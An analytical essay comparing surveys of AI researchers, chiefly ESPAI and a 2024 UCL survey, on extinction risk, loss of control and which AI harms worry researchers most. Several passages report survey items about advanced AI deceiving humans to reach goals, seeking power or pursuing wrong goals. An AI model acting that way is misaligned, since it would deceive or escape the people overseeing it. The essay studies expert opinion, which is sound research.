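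The median for an "extremely bad" result from HLMI was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Both can fall without changing the median if the drop is among the highest answers.

That fall is surprising because, between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and large numbers of people signed two public letters about the dangers of AI. Respondents' forecast for HLMI also moved 13 years closer, yet on average they gave a lower probability to the worst outcome. The growth from two venues to six doesn't explain the fall, since Sandkühler and colleagues found that authors from the original two answered much like the whole 2023 sample. Unfinished surveys might explain some of it, because only 73% of respondents reached the end in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. If the people who left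 early in 2022 were mostly those who found the risk questions absurd, the 48% was too high to begin with.

Most respondents were still optimists. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave "extremely good" outcomes at least a 5% chance. An optimist could also be among the 38% who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. For example, a researcher might put 15% on "extremely good", 40% on "on balance good", 20% on neutral, 15% on "on balance bad" and 10% on "extremely bad", for a total of 55% on good outcomes and 25% on bad ones.

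The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for an "extremely bad" outcome didn't change.

The direct questions produced higher averages. For the open version, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median, so a minority of respondents typed in very high probabilities.

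Largely the same people gave lower answers to the HLMI question than to the direct questions. One would expect higher answers, because the HLMI question assumes that HLMI arrives and "extremely bad" covers extinction and anything else a respondent considers comparably awful. The format may explain the difference. Respondents to the HLMI question had to divide 100 points among five outcomes, so every point they gave to "extremely bad" had to come from another outcome. For the direct questions, they just typed a single number.

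The answers can also be consistent, because an AI that falls short of HLMI might cause the deaths, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen. In *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, an online discussion of the results, one reader suggested that some people may think severe disempowerment would be good. Probably few researchers hold that view, so the format seems the better explanation. If so, the share of researchers who give at least 10% can change by several points without anyone's opinion of AI changing.

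### A part that looks likelier than the whole

AI could cause extinction because people fail to control it, or in other ways, such as a terrorist group using an obedient system to design a pathogen. Extinction from AI by any route must therefore be at least as probable as extinction from a failure to control it. Yet the median answer was 10% for the question about failure to control AI and 5% for the open question.

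This can happen without any respondent contradicting themselves, because one group of 661 people answered the control version and a separate group of 1,321 answered the open version.

The medians exaggerate a small difference between the groups because people tend to answer in round numbers, such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and seldom choose 7%. In the open version of ESPAI, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. That is just under half, so the median was the next popular answer down, 5%. In the control version, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median was 10%.

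Luck in who received which version could produce a gap of that size. The standard error of the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ people, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

With shares of 0.47 and 0.51 in groups of 1,321 and 661, the standard error of the difference is about 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. If the wording had no effect, a gap of four points or more would still occur in roughly one comparison in ten.

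Chance is a less plausible explanation because in the previous round, in 2022, the open version also had a median of 5% and the control version 10%. The groups in that round were small, 149 and 162 people, so this isn't decisive. But the wording may well affect the answers. Psychologists have found that people often judge a specific story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, because the specific one is easier to picture. The control version describes how things go wrong, which respondents to the open version have to imagine for themselves.

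Subtracting one median from another therefore doesn't show how much of the danger researchers attribute to loss of control and how much to malicious use. That would require asking the same people about both. The comparison does hint that many researchers find it plausible that people will fail to control AI and that the result will be a disaster. If most respondents had been thinking of terrorists and dictators when they answered the open version, answers to the control version should have been much lower, and they weren't. Neither version shows whether respondents picture the machine as hostile.

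Fewer respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in the hundred-year version than in the open version (41% against 47%), which is logical because it covers a shorter period. The reader who commented in *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. Both versions had a median of 5%, which suggests that most respondents would agree.

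### Other groups and other questions

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a poll of AAAI Fellows on when superintelligence would arrive. About two-thirds of those who replied chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni's headline was "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that he had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about timing.

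ESPAI's first round, held the same year, supports them on this point. Its respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, 45 years away, yet their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. People can expect a machine to be far off and still think it might be disastrous. But a median of 5% doesn't prove that the respondents were worried, since someone can assign a probability to an event and rarely think about it.

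Later surveys asked about the danger itself. Sandkühler and colleagues compare ESPAI with several of them, including a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang's team, a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics by Julian Michael's team, and a 2022 forecasting study by Ezra Karger's team. In Karger's study, specialists in several fields and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave estimates before attending a summit on existential security.

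| Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, 2019 | HLMI turns out "extremely bad" | Median 2% |
| 327 computational linguists, 2022 | Whether a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% agreed |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI makes humanity extinct by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI makes humanity extinct by 2100 | Median 3% |
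| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | AI makes humanity extinct by 2100 | Median 2% |
| 15 general existential-risk experts, 2022 | AI makes humanity extinct by 2100 | Median 4.75% |
| 59 leaders in safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

Zhang's survey is the closest to ESPAI in method. Her team surveyed authors from the same two conferences as ESPAI did in 2016 and 2022, and offered the same range of outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the two questions as similar but not identical. Taken at face value, the median went from 5% to 2% and back to 5% in six years. There is no obvious reason for researchers to have become calmer in 2019 and then changed their minds again, so the difference more likely comes from the wording or from who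 answered. A three-percentage-point gap between two surveys of this kind isn't enough to show a trend.

The linguists agreed or disagreed that it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could lead to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", so their answers are not probability estimates. Someone who puts the chance at 2% might give either answer. The statement also includes catastrophes that many people would survive, so it sets a lower threshold than extinction. But it covers only decisions made by AI systems, which excludes a person deliberately using AI as a weapon. It could cover both a system with a wrong goal and a badly designed warning system that starts a war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, about 5%.

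The AI experts in Karger's study gave a median about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. One could argue that each group lacks the other's expertise, whether in probability or in AI. The superforecasters' good record on elections and oil prices may also be weak evidence that they can forecast an event that has never happened. The estimate for the AI experts is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%, so it is compatible with ESPAI's 5%. The AI experts were also judging a narrower event, since ESPAI counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

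The safety leaders judged nearly the same outcome as ESPAI's hundred-year version, over a somewhat shorter period, yet their median was five times as high and their mean was 34%. Some of the difference may reflect the progress of AI between October 2023 and February 2026, but most of it probably reflects who chooses to work on AI safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an even higher mean, 50.5%, for the audience at the Harvard event. Neither group represents machine-learning researchers in general.

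A 2023 survey, which Sandkühler and colleagues also cite, asked 216 computer science professors how optimistic they were about where "we will land with AI in the end". About 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% were somewhat or extremely pessimistic, which is close to the balance of opinion in ESPAI. The survey didn't ask about catastrophe, so these results aren't evidence that professors see no serious danger.

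### Who didn't answer

After Grace posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on a discussion forum, one reader questioned the value of a survey with a 15% response rate. The reader argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently.

It is possible to work out how much this could matter. Call a researcher "worried" if they give catastrophe at least 10%. Let t be the true share of worried researchers, s the share among those who responded, and r the number of times likelier a worried researcher is to respond. Then

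t = s / (s + r(1 − s)).

If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the observed 38% would mean a true share of 17%, and the observed 51% a true share of 26%. After this large correction, about one researcher in five would still give catastrophe at least a 10% chance. For the 38% figure, such a difference in response rates would mean that about a third of worried researchers answered the survey and only a ninth of the others did.

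Several facts make so large an imbalance unlikely. Few recipients could have known what the survey contained. Another 492 people opened it and left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its work on AI risk. The response hardly varied between combinations. She doesn't present this as a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

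Few people who started the 2023 survey dropped out. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried, and the next least worried 5% skipped the final question, on extinction. If they were all counted, the median would fall at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still a 5% probability.

The most convincing check for self-selection looks at respondents who had thought little about the subject. Grace's team asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3% said "a great deal". Among those who said "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey to make a point about the subject. The check supports the median more strongly than it supports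 the share giving at least 10%, because respondents who had thought more about the subject had a higher median of 9%.

The team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. The groups differed in several ways:

- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
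- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond.

Most of these gaps matter less than they might appear to. Industry and academic respondents had the same median for extinction, 5%. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The median for extinction was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America, so a fully representative sample might look slightly more worried. However, only 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, which points the other way.

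None of this information shows what a non-respondent thinks about AI. Two people with the same employer, age and number of citations may disagree completely, and one of them may have deleted the invitation because of their views. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part, but only twelve did. Two of them said, among other motives, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention to systemic problems. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of people can't show how common such refusals are. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to take part and measuring how much the answers change, which would be a better test than any it has run so far.

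### What the questions meant, and what the numbers meant

Scientific American links ESPAI to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will do the most good and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The movement's critics think this attention to speculative futures distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and violations of labour rights. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI risk, paid for ESPAI. Grace answers that such funding has been easy to find, so she has little reason to flatter anyone, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if she meant to introduce it. This is a fair reply to the charge of rigging the results, but people who worry about extinction can also write slanted questions without meaning to.

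Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president, objected to the tone of the questions on roughly those grounds. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents considered everyday problems, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction at all. The HLMI question also covers wonderful and terrible outcomes equally. Zhang's 2%, from a similar list of outcomes, is further evidence that such a list doesn't force a median of 5%. Still, the other half of ESPAI's respondents saw extinction mentioned before the everyday problems, and extinction is the only example the HLMI question gives of an extremely bad outcome. Comparing the two halves would test Dietterich's objection directly.

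Tim van Erven's complaint that the survey doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction is harder to answer. The version of the question that mentions "inability to control" AI is more specific, and people who received it gave answers at least as high as the others. But the phrase is still vague. It could mean a system that resists correction, or many companies that depend on software nobody dares to switch off, so respondents could give the same probability while imagining different disasters.

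The outcome is vague too. AI Impacts sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small share of the probability. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and researchers often seem more concerned about other matters. "Extinction" may also make respondents think of different causes than "permanent and severe disempowerment" does. These answers therefore don't support the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone.

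People who answer "5%" may not mean one in twenty. In Karger's research, college graduates who were not specialists estimated the existential risk from AI. Some named a percentage. Others first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A drop that large would turn 5% into about one in twenty million.

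Grace gives several reasons to think that ESPAI doesn't suffer from this. Someone who believes the chance is tiny but feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and those answers can't all be attempts to express a tiny chance. If seeing a few rare events made people revise their estimates so drastically, one would expect those who had thought longest about the subject to give lower numbers, but they gave somewhat higher ones. Grace also knows of only one study that has observed the effect.

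Her first two points are persuasive about the median. The third is weaker, because people may think about AI risk for years without comparing it with lightning, and because worry may have led them to think about it. None of this establishes which form of the question gives the more accurate answer. The "1 in X" form might correct a bad habit of choosing 5%, or it might push people towards tiny numbers by showing them tiny numbers. Giving half of the next round's respondents the "1 in X" form would at least show whether researchers react as the college graduates did.

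Researchers who answer sincerely may still forecast poorly. Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that experts on a subject often predict its future badly, and their own results give an example. Respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2047, but of being able to do every job only by 2116, although a job is made up of tasks. If rewording a question about dates can move the answer by almost 70 years, a few percentage points on a question about extinction are weak evidence. Averages of many rough guesses can still be accurate, as they sometimes are in other fields, but only when the errors cancel out, and surveying more researchers won't correct an error that most of them share.

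## Surveys that ask which dangers worry researchers most

A researcher can give human extinction a 5% chance and hardly think about it again, so surveys have to ask about worry directly. Two large surveys have done so. In 2023, Grace's team gave ESPAI's respondents lists of possible dangers to rate. In 2024, the UCL team asked researchers to name one worry in their own words. In both surveys, respondents worried mostly about what people will do with AI and less about what AI might do on its own.

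### ESPAI's eleven scenarios

Grace's team described eleven things that could go wrong and asked 1,345 respondents whether each deserves no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The table gives the share who chose "substantial" or "extreme" for each, where Sandkühler and colleagues report it.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
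| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse | A third or more |
| A powerful AI system has its goals set wrongly and causes a catastrophe | A third or more |
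| People spend less time with each other and more with AI | A third or more |
| Powerful AI systems with the wrong goals leave people a smaller part in decisions | A third or more |
| Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning | A third or more |

In most of the top scenarios, people cause the harm by making deepfakes, engineering viruses or running a police state. The scenario about manipulating public opinion is less clear, because it describes "AI systems" doing the manipulating without specifying whether anyone directed them to.

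Two of the scenarios describe misalignment, with AI that has the wrong goals causing a catastrophe in one and reducing human decision-making in the other. Sandkühler and colleagues chart the shares for these two without printing the numbers, but other reported figures narrow them down. AI Impacts notes in a summary of the results that every scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from at least a third of participants. Sandkühler and colleagues add in the January 2024 version of their paper that six scenarios passed 50%. The top five in the table account for five of those six, so at most one of the misalignment scenarios passed 50%, and perhaps neither did. In the chart, which orders the scenarios from most to least extreme concern, the catastrophe comes seventh and the loss of human decision-making tenth.

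So at least a large minority of researchers are seriously concerned about a powerful system with the wrong goal, but more are seriously concerned about deepfakes. We can't tell why from the ratings. Sandkühler and colleagues point out that a scenario might seem concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. One respondent might choose "extreme" for deepfakes because they already exist, and another might choose "extreme" for the engineered virus because it could kill millions.

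None of the eleven scenarios features a machine that wants to hurt people. Respondents could add their own, but only 115 did. If many of them had feared a malevolent machine, more would probably have added a scenario, although some might have put that fear under the wrong-goal scenarios. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with what researchers have argued in writing.

### What researchers expect of AI in 2043

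ESPAI also asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and between 649 and 667 people answered. According to Sandkühler and colleagues, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, 81% that they would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics, and 69% that they would frequently behave in ways that surprise humans.

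Of the eleven traits, only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below "even chance", which the survey defined as 40% to 60%. Sandkühler and colleagues call this trait arguably the most sinister, because a prominent argument for extinction-level danger depends on it.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi quotes another of the traits, that AI systems will "sometimes deceive humans to achieve a goal without this being intended by humans". Only the power-seeking trait fell below even chance, so the typical respondent must have thought this kind of deception at least about as likely as not. The wording describes deception as a means to a goal, which is misalignment but doesn't require any wish to harm.

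These answers fit Russell's argument only in part. The typical respondent expects systems to pursue goals in ways nobody planned and thinks it quite possible that they will mislead people, but doubts that they will seek power, which is the step instrumental convergence predicts. The doubt is more striking because a single advanced system that sought power would have been enough to count. Still, a median below 40% is compatible with a meaningful risk of catastrophe. Someone could give power-seeking a 30% chance, expect people to contain it five times out of six, and arrive at a 5% chance of catastrophe.

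In another question, 912 respondents estimated whether users of typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% thought it likely or very likely. This matters for every kind of danger, because people who can't see why a system acts as it does will struggle to tell a harmless quirk from a wrong goal. Sandkühler and colleagues mention unjust bias as one result of reasoning nobody can inspect, and a capable agent hiding its pursuit of harm as another.

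### What researchers made of Russell's argument

About half of ESPAI's respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that a capable machine gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces the summary, which begins by saying that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. These respondents therefore judged a danger that explicitly doesn't depend on a machine becoming conscious and turning against its makers.

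Of the 1,322 people who rated its importance, 41% called it a very important problem and 13% put it among the most important in the field. Another 32% called it moderately important, 9% said it was not important and 5% said it was not a real problem. A majority (57%) considered it harder than other problems in AI, and 13% considered it easier.

Respondents then compared the value of working on this problem now with the value of working on other problems in the field. Of those who answered, 31% said it is more valuable, 30% said less valuable, and 39% said about the same.

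An important problem may still not be the best one to work on now. Respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, so some may have thought the work could wait until researchers know what such a machine looks like. Others may have thought the problem so hard that effort would be wasted, or other problems just as important. Grace's team didn't ask for reasons. Thezvi finds it absurd that so few placed the problem among the field's most important, and notes that the share had been 21% a year earlier, though he says the drop may be noise. But Sandkühler and colleagues found that researchers in 2022 and 2023 rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than researchers had in 2016.

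The 54% probably overstates how many researchers share Russell's fears. Respondents rated his case just after reading it, without seeing a reply such as LeCun's. The problem also has minor forms, so a researcher who has watched a game-playing program exploit a loophole in its score may sincerely call it very important without expecting it to endanger anyone. Still, only 14% dismissed the problem as unreal or unimportant, which is evidence against the idea that the profession regards wrong goals as science fiction.

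### The UCL survey

In ESPAI, Grace's team chose the dangers and the respondents rated them. O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to know which dangers researchers would raise themselves. They collected 43,325 papers from arXiv and wrote to randomly selected authors between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They sent two reminders and offered no payment.

Three-quarters of the respondents included in the analysis said their job mostly involved AI, and another fifth said it somewhat involved AI. About 71% had a doctorate and 81% were men. The respondents worked in 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The survey was available only in English, which may have kept some researchers from taking part.

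About 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. The team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote a response.

The percentages depend on the team's judgement in categorising thousands of sentences. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help, so people read the answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. The team then assigned every answer up to three categories. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer received roughly 1.4 categories, even though the question asked for one thing.

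Malicious use was the most common code (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which the UCL team describes as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, got 3.4%. The table groups the codes most relevant to researchers' fears, though the grouping is not the team's. Because one answer can carry several codes, each total is the maximum share of answers that could fall in that group.

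| What the worry is about | Codes and their shares | At most |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI to harm or deceive | Malicious use 10.6%, misinformation 8.8%, manipulation 1.9%, fraud 0.9% | 22.2% |
| Jobs, money and corporate power | Jobs 7.1%, power concentration 3.9%, inequality 3.8%, profit motive 3.2%, tech companies 2.1% | 20.1% |
| People using AI badly or too much | Misuse 9.9%, overuse 3.3%, uncritical use 3.0% | 16.2% |
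| Faults in the systems | Bias 4.5%, performance 4.0%, black box 3.8%, security 1.2% | 13.5% |
| Mistaken beliefs about AI | Public understanding 5.4%, hype 5.1%, expert understanding 1.6%, treating AI as human 0.5% | 12.6% |
| Loss of control or catastrophe | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4%, advanced AI 2.0%, safety 1.6%, disempowerment 1.0% | 12.0% |

Researchers mentioned faults in the systems only slightly more often than loss of control. These faults, which include chatbots that confidently state falsehoods and models whose workings nobody can explain, are the closest thing in the answers to bounded technical risk. If machine-learning researchers worried only about such faults, this group of answers should have been far larger, but they wrote about other people more often than about these faults.

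The respondent who dismissed the "SkyNet-like scenario" also dismissed HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and feared certain users of AI instead, namely "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". Another respondent complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil in itself, as if we lived in a science-fiction film. O'Donovan and colleagues chose one example answer to print for each code, so these quotations can't show how common such views are. But none of the codes describes a machine with ill will, and the nearest example, "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", gives no motive for the takeover.

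About a tenth of the answers were about hype or the public's failure to understand AI. One was a worry that people can't recognise that current AI is "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Similarly, 55% of 671 ESPAI respondents thought that concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A person can think that others worry for bad reasons and still see a real danger, and quite a few respondents probably do, given how many put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

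### How much the codes can bear

The team's main finding is that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks. The chance error in that figure is about 0.6 percentage points either way, but how the coders categorised the answers matters much more.

O'Donovan and colleagues kept malicious use as a single code but split worries about losing control across five. They coded an answer about decisions made by AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests" under alignment and control, and one about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment. The five shares add up to 12.0%, which would put loss of control slightly ahead of malicious use, but this is an upper limit because one answer could carry several codes. If the codes overlapped as much as possible, with three on every answer, the true share would be 4%. It is probably closer to 12%, judging by how little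 another group of codes overlapped. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and those four shares add up to 26.8%, so few of those answers carried two of the codes.

Some of the 12% doesn't belong there. The example for the code "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which hardly expresses a fear. Merging codes on one side is also inconsistent unless the other side's codes are merged too. Combining malicious use with misinformation, manipulation and fraud gives about 22%, which restores the original order. The codes for malicious use and misuse also overlap. Misuse is supposed to mean incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example refers to a powerful tool "in the wrong hands".

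Most codes record the source of a harm, but the code for existential risk records its size. An answer saying that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that kills everyone fits both malicious use and existential risk, and a coder could have given it both codes. If the respondent wrote only "terrorists with AI", though, the coder couldn't tell how large a harm they feared. The 10.6% for malicious use may therefore include people who expect stolen passwords and people who expect the end of civilisation, and readers can't use the published table to separate the two groups.

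The 3.4% also looks larger when compared with the other shares. No item in the list got more than 10.6%, and an even spread over the 50 codes in the published table would have given each about 2.7%.

### Can both surveys be right?

A researcher might give extinction from AI a 10% chance, mostly after 2050, and also be 95% sure that AI-made falsehoods will damage elections within five years. If she gave that extinction probability in ESPAI, she would be among the 38% to 51% who give at least 10%. If the UCL team asked for her one greatest worry, she might well write "misinformation", because it is nearly certain and already happening, and she would be counted in the 8.8% rather than the 3.4%. Both answers would be sincere and consistent with each other.

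Thezvi would not let her off so easily. He writes that if he thought there was a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, he would have "extreme" concern about it, and that he does. Multiplying probability by harm supports him. If the damaged elections count as 1 unit of harm and extinction as H units, misinformation comes out worse only when

0.95 × 1 > 0.10 × H,

that is, when H is below 9.5. Hardly anybody thinks extinction is less than ten times as bad as some damaged elections. So the researcher is consistent in what she believes, but she isn't ranking her worries by expected harm.

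Thezvi offers two explanations for such answers. People may, for social reasons, choose the worries that respectable colleagues have. Or they may picture a machine that outdoes humans at everything when a question mentions one, and today's chatbots when asked only what is concerning. The second explanation seems more plausible, because the wording of the surveys encourages it. Respondents to ESPAI's question about HLMI are told to assume that such a machine will exist, whereas those asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" have to decide which AI to think about, and in summer 2024 they presumably often thought of a chatbot.

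The UCL data give good evidence that a worry can be common even if few respondents name it in the open question, which allowed only one answer. In another part of the survey, a large majority agreed that they worry that some people will suffer more from AI than others, and that some will benefit more. Yet only 3.8% of answers to the open question were about inequality. When respondents picked harms from a list, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open question, privacy got 4.0% and training data 1.1%.

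The two sets of results can both be right. Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers, 380 to 510 put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, as in ESPAI, and 34 name existential risk as their top worry, as in the UCL survey. Then at most one in 11 to one in 15 of those who give the high probabilities name it first. With the broader 12% figure for loss of control, the ratio is at most about one in three or four. Both ratios are plausible, and either would mean that most researchers who see a substantial chance of catastrophe don't treat it as their main concern.

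Differences between the samples probably matter less. ESPAI's respondents had published at leading venues, while the UCL team also reached people who apply AI in other sciences. But the same pattern appears within ESPAI, where far more respondents were concerned about deepfakes than about AI having the wrong goals. Non-response can't easily account for the gap either. The formula from the discussion of ESPAI's response rate can be applied in reverse here. If people whose top worry is existential risk had been only a third as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, their true share would still be just under 10%. For their true share to be 38%, they would need to have been about 17 times less likely to answer.

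Everybody who rated ESPAI's scenarios also answered its question about HLMI, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers. Anyone could therefore check whether the respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10% also found the wrong-goal scenarios extremely concerning. If they did not, the frames explanation would look stronger. Thezvi wanted to see correlations of this kind. A new survey could also put the open question and the probability question to the same people, in random order.

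### What the two teams say about each other

O'Donovan and colleagues think ESPAI's framing makes its findings less valuable. They say it presents researchers as having special insight into the future, when experts close to a technology are often uncertain about it. They also object that asking for the probability of extinction doesn't let respondents frame the risk in another way, and they note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

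Some of this criticism is right. Respondents can't express doubts in a percentage as they could in a sentence, and ESPAI's extinction question measures belief about one outcome that its designers chose. But the criticism is unfair to the rest of the survey, which asked about inequality, bias, authoritarian rule and seven or eight other matters. Sandkühler and colleagues also say that AI researchers are not expert forecasters. Van Erven, an ESPAI respondent who regretted taking part, told Scientific American that vague notions of extinction serve as "a smokescreen" for more urgent problems. ESPAI's own list of scenarios provides some of the best evidence that his colleagues care about those problems.

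AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey is 53% larger than ESPAI but worse in most important ways. It points out that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. It also found no reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and notes that the UCL team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace's team had also tested ESPAI's questions beforehand on volunteers who explained their thinking aloud as they answered.

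The 4% covers only the answers that the UCL team analysed, so it is fairer to compare the two surveys stage by stage.

| Stage | ESPAI, 2023 | UCL survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted in the published results | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI's response rate is a little over twice the other survey's when counting everyone who opened the survey, and nearly three times as high when counting only those who finished, so comparing 15% with 4% exaggerates the gap. Part of the gap may also come from dead addresses, which Grace's team removed before calculating. Including them lowers ESPAI's rate from 15% to 14%.

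O'Donovan and colleagues kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which probably explains why 1,058 of the 5,318 completed surveys are missing from the analysis. Dropping people who haven't given consent is normal research ethics, although a fifth is a surprisingly large share to lose that way. AI Impacts also complains that the UCL team was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey. That criticism was of an earlier publication of the results, and the March 2026 paper does explain the choice, giving the website, the four categories, the dates and the random selection.

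AI Impacts has the better case on non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, but they don't estimate how much this matters. Each survey might have attracted researchers who already shared its sponsor's concerns, about society for UCL's department that studies science and society, and about extinction for AI Impacts. Grace's team checked for this problem in several ways. The UCL team could easily have done the same, for instance by comparing the citation counts of people who did and didn't answer.

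O'Donovan and colleagues also go further than their data when they interpret the open question. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. But 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match humans across a wide range of intellectual work. A person may see AI as normal technology and still expect AGI, because Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis doesn't require AI to stay weak. Still, if half of researchers think AGI is inevitable, the profession hasn't ruled out very powerful machines.

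Researchers' main worries also vary with whether they think AGI is inevitable. Among those who do, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't. Hype was the main worry of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. This is what one would expect if people worry about the AI they think is coming. Still, about 95% of the researchers who think AGI is inevitable named something other than existential risk or alignment.

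Other differences between groups were modest. Women mentioned bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%), and researchers at companies mentioned hype more often than those at universities (7% against 4%). The team compared groups by five characteristics across dozens of codes, so a few small differences could be due to chance, but the gap over hype is probably too large to be one of them.

Each team tends to present its own question as the one that reveals what researchers think. AI Impacts wants to refute the claim that nobody in AI is worried about existential risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues want to correct the impression that existential risk dominates researchers' minds. Both succeed. O'Donovan's team also refers readers to Grace's defence of ESPAI, calling it an interesting response. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao's team, which O'Donovan and colleagues also describe,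 suggests why both can succeed. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

### Answers from before 2025

ESPAI's 2023 round closed in October 2023 and the UCL survey in July 2024, so neither reflects events in 2025 or 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. It adds that experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe, people using very powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. UCL respondents who feared the use of AI as a weapon would probably have been classed under malicious use, however many deaths they had in mind.

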